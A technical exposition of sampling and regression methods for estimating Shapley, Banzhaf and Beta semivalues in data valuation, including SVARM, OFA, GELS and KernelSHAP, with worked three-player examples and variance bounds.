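Each round of one draw per player takes about n evaluations with random orders, or 2n if every contribution gets its own pair of evaluations. The total is of order (n²/ε²) · log(n/δ). One factor of n is the cost of a round, and the other comes from requiring greater accuracy for each player. (Li and Yu print a constant of 2 instead of 8, which is correct if the worths lie between 0 and u.)

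For worths between 0 and 1, such as accuracies, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 33,000 orders of 24 players, or 760,000 evaluations. With 48 players, it requires 3.4 million evaluations.

Many games need far fewer. If a game is monotone, meaning that adding a player never lowers the worth, the contributions in one order are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so their squares also sum to at most 1. Averaging over k orders then gives a mean squared error of at most 1/k. By Chebyshev's inequality, 1/(δε²) = 2,000 orders are enough for any number of players. With 24 players, that takes 46,000 evaluations. Training games are usually only roughly monotone, since some examples harm the model.

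### Cutting orders short

When the players are training examples, the last ones to join an order usually change the utility little. Kwon and Zou point out that for a log-likelihood utility, the contribution to a coalition S shrinks like 1/|S|² under mild conditions. In one experiment, they gave wrong labels to a tenth of 200 training examples. The average contributions of correctly and wrongly labeled examples were clearly different in small coalitions, but above a size of about 150 they were indistinguishable on all the data sets they plotted.

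Truncated permutation sampling saves these evaluations. It computes U(all players) once, stops each order as soon as the current worth is within a tolerance τ of that value, and records a contribution of zero for everyone who has not yet joined. For example, suppose there are 100 players and U(S) = |S|/(|S| + 1). With τ = 0.05, every order stops after 16 players, so the same budget covers about six times as many orders. Each player's estimate is then about 5 percent too low on average, and sampling more orders does not remove this bias.

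If adding a player never lowers the worth, the total bias across all players is at most τ, because the missing contributions in each order are non-negative and sum to less than τ. Otherwise, large gains and losses can cancel, so the worth can come close to its final value while the remaining players still have large contributions.

Truncation also suits some semivalues better than others. It has little effect on Beta(4,1), which gives little weight to large coalitions, but it may remove most of what a semivalue that emphasizes large coalitions, such as Beta(1,4), is supposed to measure.

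### Sampling each coalition size separately

Part of the variance in permutation sampling comes from chance differences in how often a player joins early or late. For player 1 in the example, one random contribution has a variance of 65. Player 1's average contributions at the three coalition sizes are 12, 15 and 30, and the differences between these averages account for 62 of the 65. The other 3 comes from differences between coalitions of the same size.

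Stratified sampling removes the first part by fixing the number of draws for each size. If player 1 gets one draw per size, the variance of the estimate is 1, compared with 65/3 ≈ 22 for three unrestricted draws. In general, with k_s independent draws for size s, the variance is

Σ m_s² · σ_s² / k_s,

where σ_s² is the variance of the player's contributions within that size. For a fixed number of draws, this is smallest when k_s is proportional to m_s · σ_s. Suppose the contributions have a standard deviation of 10 at a tenth of the sizes and 1 at the rest. For the Shapley value, the best allocation then has a third of the variance of an equal one.

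Maleki and colleagues stratified by coalition size in 2013. In 2017, *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, by Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, added the optimal allocation and reported gains from stratification of around 30 percent on average and more than 80 percent at best. The σ_s are unknown in advance, so some of the budget must go toward estimating them.

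The difficulty is the number of strata. Each of the n players has one for each of n coalition sizes, so with 100 players there are 10,000 averages to estimate. One way to get a draw for each with relatively few evaluations is to take a random order and shift it cyclically, so that each player occupies each position once. In the example, the orders (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) give estimates of 20, 10 and 6, close to the true 19, 10 and 7. With three players, the shifts use all eight coalitions, so they save no evaluations. In general they use n(n − 1) + 2 coalitions, which is 554 for 24 players and 9,902 for 100. A smaller budget cannot cover every size for every player this way.

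### Owen's integral over the joining probability

Let f_i(t) be player i's weighted Banzhaf value with joining probability t. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that player i's Shapley value is the integral of f_i(t) from 0 to 1. For player 1 in the example, f_1(t) = 12 + 6t + 12t², which rises from 12 at t = 0 to 30 at t = 1. Player 1's Shapley value is the integral, 12 + 3 + 4 = 19.

Drawing t at random from the interval and then drawing a coalition gives an unbiased estimate of the integral. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues did this in one of the methods they compared with DU-Shapley. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020), Okhrati and Lipani instead use the grid t = 0, 1/Q, 2/Q, …, 1 and draw M coalitions at each point, a method they call Owen sampling. Their printed algorithm sums over Q + 1 grid points but divides by Q, so with Q = 10 a player whose marginal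 contribution is always 1 gets an estimate of 1.1.

Dividing by Q + 1 corrects that, but a bias remains because the two endpoints count as much as the interior points. With Q = 2, player 1's estimate has expected value (12 + 18 + 30)/3 = 20, however many coalitions one draws. With Q = 10, the expected value is 19.2. In *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) explain why Owen sampling is biased and propose unbiased variants that stratify either the interval or the coalition sizes. For example, one can divide the interval into Q equal parts and draw t at random within each.

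A better integration rule can also help. Simpson's rule weights the three points 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, which gives player 1 a value of exactly 19. But the result is accurate only if the estimates of f_i(t) at the grid points are accurate.

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combine Simpson's rule with sampling that selects small and large coalitions more often. At each grid point, they divide a few draws among the coalition sizes and weight each coalition to correct for its chance of selection. If a selected size has at most 100 coalitions, they evaluate all of them. Each extra coalition gets the same weight as a regular draw, which changes the quantity the method estimates.

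With 15 players and t = 1/2, there are 91 coalitions of two other players and 3,432 of seven, so the coalitions of seven should count about 38 times as much in total. If each of these sizes gets one draw, the method evaluates one coalition of seven, with a weight proportional to 3,432, and all 91 coalitions of two, each with a weight proportional to 91. The coalitions of two then have a total weight proportional to 91 · 91 = 8,281, more than twice that of the coalition of seven.

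Liu and colleagues prove that the result is an unbiased estimate of a semivalue and give its size weights in closed form. With the default settings, most of the weight goes to the smallest and largest coalitions, so this semivalue is not the Shapley value. The weights depend on the number of players, the grid, the budget and the threshold of 100. Increasing the budget can therefore change which semivalue is estimated, as well as the sampling error.

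This may not matter for ranking. Liu and colleagues judged rankings of a model's input features by removing the top-ranked features, retraining, and measuring how fast performance fell. By this test, the exact Shapley ranking was best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. On concrete-strength data with 15 features and a model made of decision trees, their method matched the exact top seven and ran 47 times as fast. These tests don't measure how close the estimates are to the Shapley values.

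### From one semivalue to another

Averaging randomly drawn marginal contributions estimates any semivalue if the draws follow that semivalue's size weights. Li and Yu call this average the sampling lift estimator. They save evaluations by reusing a coalition drawn for one player, swapping that player with each of the others in turn. If the program stores the worths it has computed, this gives one contribution for each of the n players from n + 1 evaluations.

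Comparing several semivalues takes many utility evaluations if each one needs a fresh sample. One can instead draw a single sample and reweight it for each semivalue. If coalition sizes in the sample follow the Shapley value's size distribution, multiplying each marginal contribution by n · m_s, where m_s is the weight another semivalue gives to size s, makes the average an unbiased estimate of that semivalue. Kwon and Zou estimate Beta Shapley values this way, and the method is known as the weighted sampling lift.

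For Beta(4,1) and three players, the multiplier is 2 when a player joins nobody, 0.8 when it joins one other player and 0.2 when it joins both. Applying these multipliers to the two random orders in the first table gives estimates of (0.2 · 30 + 2 · 12)/2 = 15 for player 1, 7.8 for player 2 and 2.4 for player 3. The true values are 14, 6.8 and 2.

However, the multipliers in reweighting add noise of their own. Player 1 joined once first and once last, so if player 1 always added exactly 1, the reweighted estimate would be (0.2 + 2)/2 = 1.1, while the sampling lift would give exactly 1.

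In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu call such multipliers amplifying factors. If the largest is C, the range in Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of C and the required number of draws by a factor of C². For Banzhaf values computed from Shapley samples, the factor is largest for middle-sized coalitions, and C grows like √n. It is 3.9 for 24 players and 8.0 for 100, so the bound for 100 players requires about 63 times as many draws. Li and Yu note that this may be too pessimistic. If all contributions have size 1, the mean square of a reweighted draw is n · Σ m_s², which is only 5.7 for 100 players.

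The opposite direction is much worse. Banzhaf samples almost never include very small or very large coalitions, and the Shapley value needs both. With 24 players, the empty coalition turns up once in 2^23 ≈ 8.4 million draws, and its multiplier is 2^23/24, or about 350,000. (Li and Yu print 2^24/24, which is twice what their formulas imply.)

Suppose each player gets 20,000 evaluations, or 10,000 marginal contributions. Coalitions of 0, 1, 2, 21, 22 or 23 other players are each expected to be drawn less than once per size. These six sizes account for a quarter of the Shapley value's weight, so most runs miss much of the value. If the empty coalition is drawn, the player's contribution to it is multiplied by 350,000/10,000 = 35 in the estimate, although its proper weight is 1/24. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare, huge overestimates balance the common omissions. In Li and Yu's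 experiment with 24 images, such large multipliers caused sudden jumps in the error.

Averaging a player's contributions within each coalition size, then adding up the averages with weights m_s, avoids the multipliers. These weights never exceed 1. A contribution to the empty coalition then has weight 1/24 in the Shapley value, even if it was sampled only once. The same averages can be used for every semivalue. For example, the three shifted orders above give player 1 averages of 12, 18 and 30, and so estimates of 20 for the Shapley value, 19.5 for the Banzhaf value and 14.8 for Beta(4,1). The true values are 19, 18 and 14.

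This works only if every size with substantial weight has at least one draw, since an average of no draws is undefined and replacing it with zero omits that size again. For the Shapley value, drawing sizes uniformly or evaluating all of the smallest and largest coalitions is therefore better than starting from Banzhaf samples.

Even without amplifying factors, each marginal contribution takes two evaluations and updates only one player's estimate. In the same experiment, Li and Yu found that averaging marginal contributions within each coalition size was much less accurate for the Banzhaf value than a method that uses every evaluated coalition to update the estimates of all 24 players.

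## Using every evaluated coalition for all players

Every evaluated coalition carries information about all n players, because each player is either in it or not. Collected by coalition, as before, the semivalue formula is

φ_i = Σ p_s · U(S) over all S that contain i, minus Σ p_(s+1) · U(S) over all S that lack i,

where s is the size of S itself. The weights in each sum add up to 1. A player's semivalue is therefore a weighted average worth of the coalitions with the player, minus a weighted average worth of the coalitions without the player. Neither average needs U(S ∪ {i}) and U(S) for the same S, so a single evaluation can count toward one of the two averages for every player. *Data Banzhaf* calls this maximum sample reuse.

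### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so both averages are unweighted. Wang and Jia draw T coalitions uniformly from all 2^n. For each player, they subtract the average worth of the sampled coalitions without the player from the average worth of those with the player.

Suppose the sample from the game with three data sets is {1, 2}, {3}, {1} and {2, 3}, with worths 18, 0, 12 and 6:

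| Player | Average with the player | Average without | Estimate | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18 + 12)/2 = 15 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | (18 + 6)/2 = 12 | (0 + 12)/2 = 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | (18 + 12)/2 = 15 | −12 | 6 |

Data set 3 never lowers the worth of a coalition, but its estimate is −12. Data set 1 is the most valuable of the three, and in this sample it happens to be in both coalitions that lack data set 3 and in neither of those that contain it. Most of the −12 therefore comes from data set 1. A marginal contribution avoids this problem because the two coalitions it compares have the same other members. Reusing every coalition for all players loses this advantage but provides more data per player.

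Whether reuse lowers the variance depends on the number of players, n. With T evaluations, each of a player's two averages has about T/2 coalitions, so the variance of the estimate is about 2(σ₊² + σ₋²)/T, where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the worths with and without the player. In the example, this averages 357/T over the three players. Sampling random marginal contributions instead takes two evaluations per sample, and each sample helps only one player, so each player gets T/6 samples and the average variance is 270/T. Reuse is therefore worse with three players, but its variance does not grow with n, while the variance from sampling marginal contributions grows in proportion to n. If the variances of the worths and of the marginal contributions stayed the same, reuse would be better from four players on, and with 24 players its variance would be about a sixth of that from sampling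 marginal contributions.

The variances depend on the game. If players don't interact, a player's marginal contribution is constant, so a single draw gives the exact value, while the reuse estimator still has sampling error. Wang and Jia compared the two methods on a game of ten artificial data points, where U(S) was the accuracy of a simple classifier. The reuse estimator's error fell much faster, and its results varied much less between runs.

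### Why the Shapley value is harder

Suppose one wants to estimate another semivalue in the same way, with plain averages of coalitions drawn from a single law that gives S the probability P(S). Among the sampled coalitions that contain i, S then appears with probability P(S)/P(i is in), which must equal p_s. Among those that lack i, it appears with probability P(S)/P(i is out), which must equal p_(s+1). Applying both conditions to a coalition with some members and some non-members gives

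p_(s+1)/p_s = P(i is in)/P(i is out)

for every size s from 1 to n − 1, if all players are equally likely to be in. The right-hand side does not depend on s, so the weights must form a geometric series. *Data Banzhaf* proves this without assuming that players are equally likely to be in. The weighted Banzhaf values satisfy the condition, with a ratio of w/(1 − w), and no other semivalue with positive weights does. For these values, one simply puts each player into the coalition with probability w and proceeds as before.

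For the Shapley value, the ratio is s/(n − s), which changes with coalition size. In the three-player game, the coalition {1} should have weight 1/3 for its member and 1/6 for each of the others, while {1, 2} should have weight 1/6 for each of its members and 1/3 for player 3. Assigning each coalition a single probability cannot produce both proportions.

### Different factors for members and non-members

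One way out is to multiply each worth by a factor that depends on whether the player is a member. Lin and colleagues introduced an estimator of this kind in 2022 under the name AME, for average marginal effect. It draws a number t from the semivalue's measure μ and lets each player join with probability t. In a simplified version, the estimate is

φ̂_i = (1/T) · Σ U(S_j) · g_i(S_j), where g_i(S_j) is 1/t_j if i is in S_j and −1/(1 − t_j) otherwise.

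Each evaluation updates the estimates for all players. Player i joins the coalition with probability t, so the factor 1/t makes up for the draws in which i is absent, and the factor 1/(1 − t) makes up for those in which i is present. For a given t, the expected estimate is the weighted Banzhaf value with joining probability t, and averaging over t drawn from μ gives the semivalue.

The factors can be very large when t is close to 0 or 1, because the mean square of g_i for a given t is 1/t + 1/(1 − t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). As Li and Yu note, AME requires the average of this quantity under μ to be finite. The average is 4 for the Banzhaf value but infinite for the Shapley value and Beta(4,1), so AME does not cover those two. The original version solves a regression problem on the sampled coalitions, which takes memory proportional to n². The simplified version needs one running total per player.

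For the Banzhaf value, the factors are 2 and −2, so the simplified AME differs from Wang and Jia's estimator only in dividing both sums by T/2 instead of by the actual numbers of coalitions with and without the player. The difference matters if all worths are large. Suppose every coalition is worth 10, and a player is in three of four sampled coalitions. Dividing by the actual counts gives 10 − 10 = 0, which is correct, while AME gives (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

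SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, works for every semivalue. It evaluates the empty and the full coalition once each and draws the others with sizes from 1 to n − 1, in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)), so that small and large coalitions come up most often. In the form that Li and Yu give, the estimate is

φ̂_i = m_n · [U(all players) − U(∅)] + (2H/T) · Σ c_i(S_j) · [U(S_j) − U(∅)],

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1), and c_i(S) is (n − s) · m_s if i is in S and −s · m_(s+1) otherwise. The factors correct for the difference between the probability of drawing a coalition and its proper weight.

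For the Shapley value of three players, the factor 2H · c_i(S) is 2 for the member of a one-player coalition and −1 for the others. In a two-player coalition, the factor is 1 for the members and −2 for the player left out. The four coalitions from the table above give player 1 the estimate 12 + (1 · 18 − 1 · 0 + 2 · 12 − 2 · 6)/4 = 19.5. The estimates for players 1, 2 and 3 are 19.5, 15 and 1.5, and the true Shapley values are 19, 10 and 7.

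SHAP-IQ draws coalition sizes from the same distribution for every semivalue, so the factors multiplying the utilities can be much larger than necessary. In a Banzhaf estimate, a coalition of half the players gets a factor of about ±14 with 24 players and ±41 with 100, while sampling coalitions uniformly gives factors of only ±2.

### Two sampling laws, or an extra player

Another solution is to sample coalitions from two distributions, one for each average. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) does this in its SVARM method. Half of the sampled coalitions are used only for the averages with the player, and have size s with probability 1/(s · H_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The other half are used only for the averages without the player, and have size s with probability 1/((n − s) · H_n).

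With three players, the first law gives each one-player coalition probability 2/11, each pair 1/11 and the full set 2/11. The coalitions containing player 1 are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and they are drawn in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 2, which matches their Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that no other pair of laws has this property for the Shapley value. For other semivalues, the first law must draw S with probability proportional to p_s, and the second with probability proportional to p_(s+1).

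SVARM reuses evaluations only in part. A coalition from the first law updates only its members, and a coalition from the second only its non-members. On average, one evaluation updates n/H_n players, which is 6.4 of 24 players or 19 of 100. After a warm-up of 2n evaluations, which gives each player one coalition of each kind, the variance of a player's estimate is at most

2H_n · (σ₊² + σ₋²) / (T − 2n),

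where σ₊² and σ₋² now refer to coalitions drawn with the Shapley weights. The method stores two averages and two counts per player, and one can stop it at any time or continue with a larger budget.

Group testing, which Jia and colleagues applied to the Shapley value in 2019, reaches the same degree of reuse by adding an imaginary player who never contributes anything. That player's Shapley value is 0, so player i's value equals the difference between the two. Such a difference depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players. In an improved version by Wang and Jia, the estimator draws coalitions from the n + 1 players, with sizes from 1 to n in proportion to 1/(s(n + 1 − s)), and evaluates them without the imaginary player. The estimate for player i is

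φ̂_i = (2H_n/T) · (total worth of the draws with i but not the imaginary player − total worth of the draws with the imaginary player but not i).

If the drawn coalition contains the imaginary player, the evaluation updates every player outside the coalition. Otherwise, it updates every player in it. The average number of players updated is again n/H_n. The factor 2H_n, which is 7.6 for 24 players, makes up for the evaluations that don't update a given player.

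### Complement contributions

Under the Shapley value, all coalition sizes have the same total weight, so one can pair the coalitions with and without a player in a different way. Zhang and colleagues (2023) subtract from U(S) the worth of S's complement, the coalition of everyone who is not in S. If i is in S, then i is not in the complement, so

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_s [average of U(S) − U(complement of S) over all S of size s that contain i].

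The estimator draws a size from 1 to n and then a coalition S of that size, evaluates S and its complement, and records the difference v. Every member of S gets v as an observation at size s, and every non-member gets −v as an observation at size n − s. Two evaluations thus update all n players. For example, {1, 2} and {3} are worth 18 and 0, so players 1 and 2 get 18 at size 2, and player 3 gets −18 at size 1. At the end, one averages each player's observations within each size and then averages over the n sizes. (The formula that Li and Yu print for the averages sums over n draws where it should sum over T.)

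The pairing is valid whenever m_s = m_(n+1−s), although Li and Yu describe this estimator as specific to the Shapley value. The condition also holds for the Banzhaf value but not for Beta(4,1).

### Averaging size by size

The Shapley value's difficulty disappears if one keeps separate averages for each coalition size. All coalitions of one size that contain player i have the same weight, and so do all those that lack i. Let A⁺_i(s) be the average worth of the coalitions of size s that contain i, and A⁻_i(s) the average for those that lack i. Every semivalue is then

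φ_i = Σ m_s · [A⁺_i(s) − A⁻_i(s−1)], summed over s = 1 to n.

Each evaluated coalition of size s updates A⁺(s) for its members and A⁻(s) for all other players, so every evaluation is used for every player. As with size-by-size averages of marginal contributions, the same averages can be used to estimate any semivalue.

This example uses the same four sampled coalitions, together with the empty and the full coalition. The coalitions with player 1 have average utilities of 12, 18 and 36 at sizes 1, 2 and 3, and those without player 1 have averages of 0, 0 and 6 at sizes 0, 1 and 2. The differences are 12, 18 and 30, the same as from the three shifted orders earlier, so the estimates are again 20 for the Shapley value and 19.5 for the Banzhaf value. Player 3's differences are 0, −6 and 18, which give a Shapley estimate of 4 and a Banzhaf estimate of 1.5. The Banzhaf estimate is too low, but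 it is much closer to the true value of 6 than the earlier estimate of −12. Player 2 has no estimate yet, because the sample contains neither {2} nor {1, 3}.

Stratified SVARM, by Kolpaczki and colleagues, uses these averages to estimate the Shapley value. It evaluates all coalitions of size 1, n − 1 and n, then runs a warm-up that gives every remaining average at least one coalition. These two steps take 195 evaluations for 24 players and 1,141 for 100. The method then draws coalitions one by one and uses each to update the averages of every player. In their experiments, it was much more accurate than plain SVARM in most games. They attribute this to the similar worths that coalitions of the same size tend to have, which leave little scatter in the averages within a size.

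### The one-sample-fits-all algorithm

Li and Yu built a general method on the same averages, which they call the one-sample-fits-all framework, or OFA. It covers all probabilistic values in their sense, and the user can choose the probabilities q_s of the different coalition sizes. It works as follows:

1. Evaluate every coalition of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n, which gives the exact values of A⁺_i(1), A⁺_i(n−1), A⁺_i(n), A⁻_i(0), A⁻_i(1) and A⁻_i(n−1) for every player.
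2. Draw a size s between 2 and n − 2 with probability q_s, and then draw a coalition S uniformly from those of size s.
3. Evaluate U(S). Include the result in the running average A⁺_i(s) for every member i of S, and in A⁻_i(s) for every non-member.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T draws. Then compute φ̂_i from the averages, using the weights m_s of whichever value is wanted.

Updating a running average with a new worth U(S) requires only the old average and the number k of worths in it, because the new average is (k · old average + U(S))/(k + 1).

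Adding a constant to every coalition's worth does not change any estimate, as long as every average has at least one draw, because the constant cancels between A⁺ and A⁻. More generally, if a coalition's worth depends only on its size, each average is exact after a single draw, and so are the estimates. Sampling error comes only from differences in worth between coalitions of the same size.

### What determines the error

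The choice of q_s matters because the budget has to cover many averages. Suppose all worths lie between −u and u, so that the worths within any group of coalitions have a variance of at most u². Of the T draws, about T · q_s have size s, and a fraction s/n of those contain player i. The average A⁺_i(s) therefore includes about T · q_s · s/n coalitions, and its variance is at most

u² · n / (T · q_s · s).

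For A⁻_i(s), n − s replaces s. In the formula for φ_i, A⁺_i(s) has the weight m_s, and A⁻_i(s) has the weight m_(s+1). Each sampled coalition enters only one of player i's averages, so the errors of the averages are independent once the number of draws in each is fixed, and their variances add up. The variance of φ̂_i is then at most about u² · D(m,q)/T, where

D(m,q) = Σ (n/q_s) · [m_s²/s + m_(s+1)²/(n−s)], summed over s = 2 to n − 2.

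The mean squared error for all n players together is at most about n · u² · D(m,q)/T. The budget required for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to D(m,q), the only part of the bound that depends on the semivalue and the sampling law.

This argument treats the number of draws in each average as known, although it is random. Li and Yu prove a rigorous version with Hoeffding's inequality. They first show that, with high probability, each average gets at least half as many draws as expected, and then bound the errors of the averages. The result is that

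(4nu²/ε²) · D(m,q) · ln(8n²/δ)

draws are enough for an (ε, δ)-approximation if ε is below a certain threshold. The threshold is unnecessary if one fixes the number of draws for each average in advance.

### The best sampling law

To find the q_s that minimize D, write a_s = n · [m_s²/s + m_(s+1)²/(n−s)], so that D = Σ a_s/q_s. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that (Σ x_s · y_s)² ≤ (Σ x_s²) · (Σ y_s²). With x_s = √(a_s/q_s) and y_s = √q_s, it gives

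(Σ √a_s)² ≤ (Σ a_s/q_s) · (Σ q_s) = D,

since the q_s sum to 1. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so no sampling law can make D smaller than that. The two sides are equal exactly when x_s is proportional to y_s, which means that q_s is proportional to √a_s. The best law is therefore

q_s ∝ √( m_s²/s + m_(s+1)²/(n−s) ).

The square root means that a size with four times the a_s of another should get only twice as many draws.

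For the Shapley value, every m_s equals 1/n, and the law becomes q_s ∝ 1/√(s(n−s)). It draws small and large coalitions more often than medium ones, because few players are members of a small coalition and few are non-members of a large one. With 24 players, size 2 comes up 1.8 times as often as size 12. The minimum of D is 4.5 for 24 players and stays below π² ≈ 9.9 for any number of players.

For the Banzhaf value, √a_s equals 2 · C(n,s)/2^n, so q_s is proportional to the number of coalitions of size s. This is the uniform sampling of Wang and Jia, except for the four sizes that OFA evaluates in full. The minimum of D is practically 4.

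These two laws suit different purposes, so someone who has not yet chosen a semivalue needs a compromise. Li and Yu look for the law that minimizes the average of D over all possible lists of size weights, with every list equally likely. Since m_s² then has the same mean for every s, the best law is the same as for the Shapley value. They call the resulting estimator OFA-A and the one with a law tuned to a specific semivalue OFA-S. The two are identical for the Shapley value.

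The next table shows D for 24 players under several laws, calculated from the formula above:

| How often each size comes up | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/√(s(n−s)), as in OFA-A | 4.5 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| All sizes equally often | 4.7 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| All coalitions equally often | 3,100 | 14,500 | 4.0 |
| Tuned to the value, as in OFA-S | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

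Tuning the law to a single value roughly halves the required budget for Beta(4,1) and cuts it by almost two thirds for the Banzhaf value. For the Banzhaf value, the penalty for using OFA-A grows with the number of players. With 100 players, D is about 30, compared with 4 for the tuned law. As with reweighted marginal contributions, a sample tuned to the Banzhaf value is nearly useless for the other two values.

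In a game of this size, OFA-A has little advantage over drawing all sizes equally often, and for the Banzhaf value it is slightly worse. An average over all possible lists of weights consists mostly of jagged lists that nobody uses, so it is a weak argument for OFA-A's distribution. Kolpaczki and colleagues found that Stratified SVARM did just as well with equal probabilities as with a distribution they had designed for it. For the Shapley value, any distribution that covers all sizes reasonably evenly is close to the best when there are few players.

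D also treats the worths in every group as equally variable, so the law that minimizes D, though best for the bound, may not be best for a particular game. For example, if the worths of medium-sized coalitions vary more than those of small ones, the best law for that game draws more medium-sized coalitions than the law that minimizes D.

### Memory

OFA stores an average and a count for each player, each coalition size from 2 to n − 2, and each of the two groups. With 3,072 players, the most that Li and colleagues tested, that makes 38 million numbers, or about 300 megabytes at eight bytes each. With 100,000 players, it would take about 320 gigabytes. The totals for coalitions that lack a player can be found by subtraction, so storing only the totals for coalitions that contain each player, plus one grand total per size, halves the memory, though it still grows with n².

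Li and colleagues derive a version of OFA that needs only one running total per player. The idea is to divide by the expected number of draws in each average, T · q_s · s/n or T · q_s · (n−s)/n, where OFA uses the actual number. The division can then take place as soon as U(S) is known, and there is no need to keep the sizes apart. The estimate is

φ̂_i = m_n · U(all players) − m_1 · U(∅) + (1/T) · Σ U(S_j) · z_i(S_j),

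where z_i(S) is n · m_s/(q_s · s) if i is in S and −n · m_(s+1)/(q_s · (n−s)) otherwise. The sizes now run from 1 to n − 1, and the formula for the best law is unchanged. With 100,000 players, the totals take less than a megabyte. SHAP-IQ is the special case in which q_s is proportional to 1/(s(n−s)) and all worths are measured from U(∅).

Under the best law, the vector z(S) has the same length for every coalition, and its square is n · D*, where D* is the minimum of D over the sizes 1 to n − 1. The mean squared error is then exactly

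(n · D* · M − ‖φ′‖²) / T,

where M is the average of U(S)² over the sampling law, and φ′ is the vector of values without the terms for the empty and the full coalition. This formula shows the price of saving memory. M depends on how large the worths are, while the error of the size-by-size averages depends only on how much they vary within a size. If the worths are accuracies with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, M is 0.65, while their variance is 0.01. Subtracting a constant close to the mean from every worth removes most of this disadvantage.

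When the budget is small, the size-by-size version can leave many averages empty. With 100 players, 1,000 draws and the best law for the Shapley value, the average A⁺_i(2) gets 0.54 draws per player, so it stays empty for about 58 percent of the players. OFA leaves an average at zero if it gets no draws, which biases the estimate. The warm-up in Stratified SVARM prevents this, but for 100 players it would use up most of the budget. The linear-memory version has no averages to fill and remains unbiased with any number of draws.

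## Estimating by weighted least squares

The averages in the previous section estimate each player's value separately, so a chance imbalance in the sample can distort them, as in the Banzhaf estimate of −12 for data set 3. A linear regression estimates all the values together by assigning each player a number so that the sum over each coalition's members is as close as possible to the coalition's worth. With suitable weights on the coalitions, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

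### The Shapley value as a regression

Charnes and colleagues published this result in 1988. The Shapley values are the numbers v_1, …, v_n that minimize

Σ k_s · [U(S) − U(∅) − (sum of v_i over the members i of S)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the v_i must add up to U(all players) − U(∅). The weights are

k_s = 1 / (C(n,s) · s · (n−s)).

With ten players, a single player has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

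In the example with three data sets, every k_s is 1/6, so all six errors have equal weight. The v_i must sum to 36. The error for {1} is 12 − v_1, and the error for {2, 3} is 6 − (36 − v_1) = v_1 − 30. These errors are zero at v_1 = 12 and v_1 = 30, and the sum of their squares is smallest at the midpoint, 21. The midpoints for v_2 and v_3 are 12 and 9. The three midpoints sum to 42, which is 6 too many, so subtracting 2 from each gives the Shapley values 19, 10 and 7.

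The weights come from the semivalue formula, collected by coalition as before. The coalitions without i are all coalitions minus those with i, so

φ_i = R_i − g, where R_i = Σ (p_s + p_(s+1)) · U(S), summed over all S except the full set that contain i,

and g is the same for every player. In the regression, every two players appear together with the same total weight. Setting the derivatives to zero therefore makes v_i equal to a weighted sum of the worths of the coalitions that contain i, plus a constant shared by all players. If the regression weights are p_s + p_(s+1), this sum is R_i. For the Shapley value, p_s + p_(s+1) = n · k_s, and the required total fixes the constant.

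### Other semivalues

Only the last step is specific to the Shapley value. For Beta(4,1) and three players, p_s + p_(s+1) is 0.8 for single players and 0.2 for pairs. The three sums R_i are then 16.8, 9.6 and 4.8, each 2.8 above the true values of 14, 6.8 and 2, so the ranking and the differences between players are right. (With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same regression weights, which is why 19, 10 and 7 differ from 18, 9 and 6 by 1 each.) Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo described a wider family of such "least square values" in 1998. It includes every semivalue once the same amount has been added to each player's value to make the total right.

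To find the constant, Li and Yu add an imaginary player, as in group testing. The regression assigns the constant to this player. It now covers coalitions of n + 1 players, and the weight of a coalition of size s is p_s. For the Banzhaf value in the example, all weights are 1/4. The weighted sums are 33, 24 and 21 for the three data sets and 15 for the imaginary player. Subtracting 15 from the other three sums gives the Banzhaf values 18, 9 and 6.

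Their estimator, GELS, samples from this larger game without solving a regression. It draws coalitions of the n + 1 players, choosing size s with probability proportional to C(n+1, s) · p_s, and keeps, for each player, the average worth of the sampled coalitions that contain that player. The estimate for player i is the difference between i's average and the imaginary player's, times a known factor. For the Shapley value, the coalitions have the same distribution as in group testing. GELS needs only n + 1 running averages, but each evaluation updates only the averages of the players in the sampled coalition.

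Li and Yu prove a query complexity of order (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) for the Banzhaf value and for Beta(a,b) when a and b are both above 1. If a or b equals 1, the bound has an extra factor of (log n)². They tested GELS on games with 24 training examples. It was among the fastest methods that work for every semivalue, and the best of all for Beta(2,2). For the Banzhaf value, Wang and Jia's reuse estimator had a lower relative error, although GELS ranked the players about as well. For the Shapley value, a variant of GELS that uses the known total instead of an imaginary player converged much faster.

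Weighted Banzhaf values have an even simpler regression. If each player joins S independently with probability w, an ordinary regression of U(S) on membership, with an intercept and no constraint, gives each player the average worth of coalitions with the player minus the average worth of those without. This difference is the weighted Banzhaf value. This is the regression behind AME when t always equals w.

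### From the full regression to a sample

The full regression needs all 2^n worths. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine learning models, solves it on a sample:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition.
2. Draw a size s from 1 to n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)), then a coalition S uniformly from those of size s, and evaluate U(S). Repeat T times.
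3. Find the v_i that have the right sum and minimize the sum of squared errors over the sampled coalitions.

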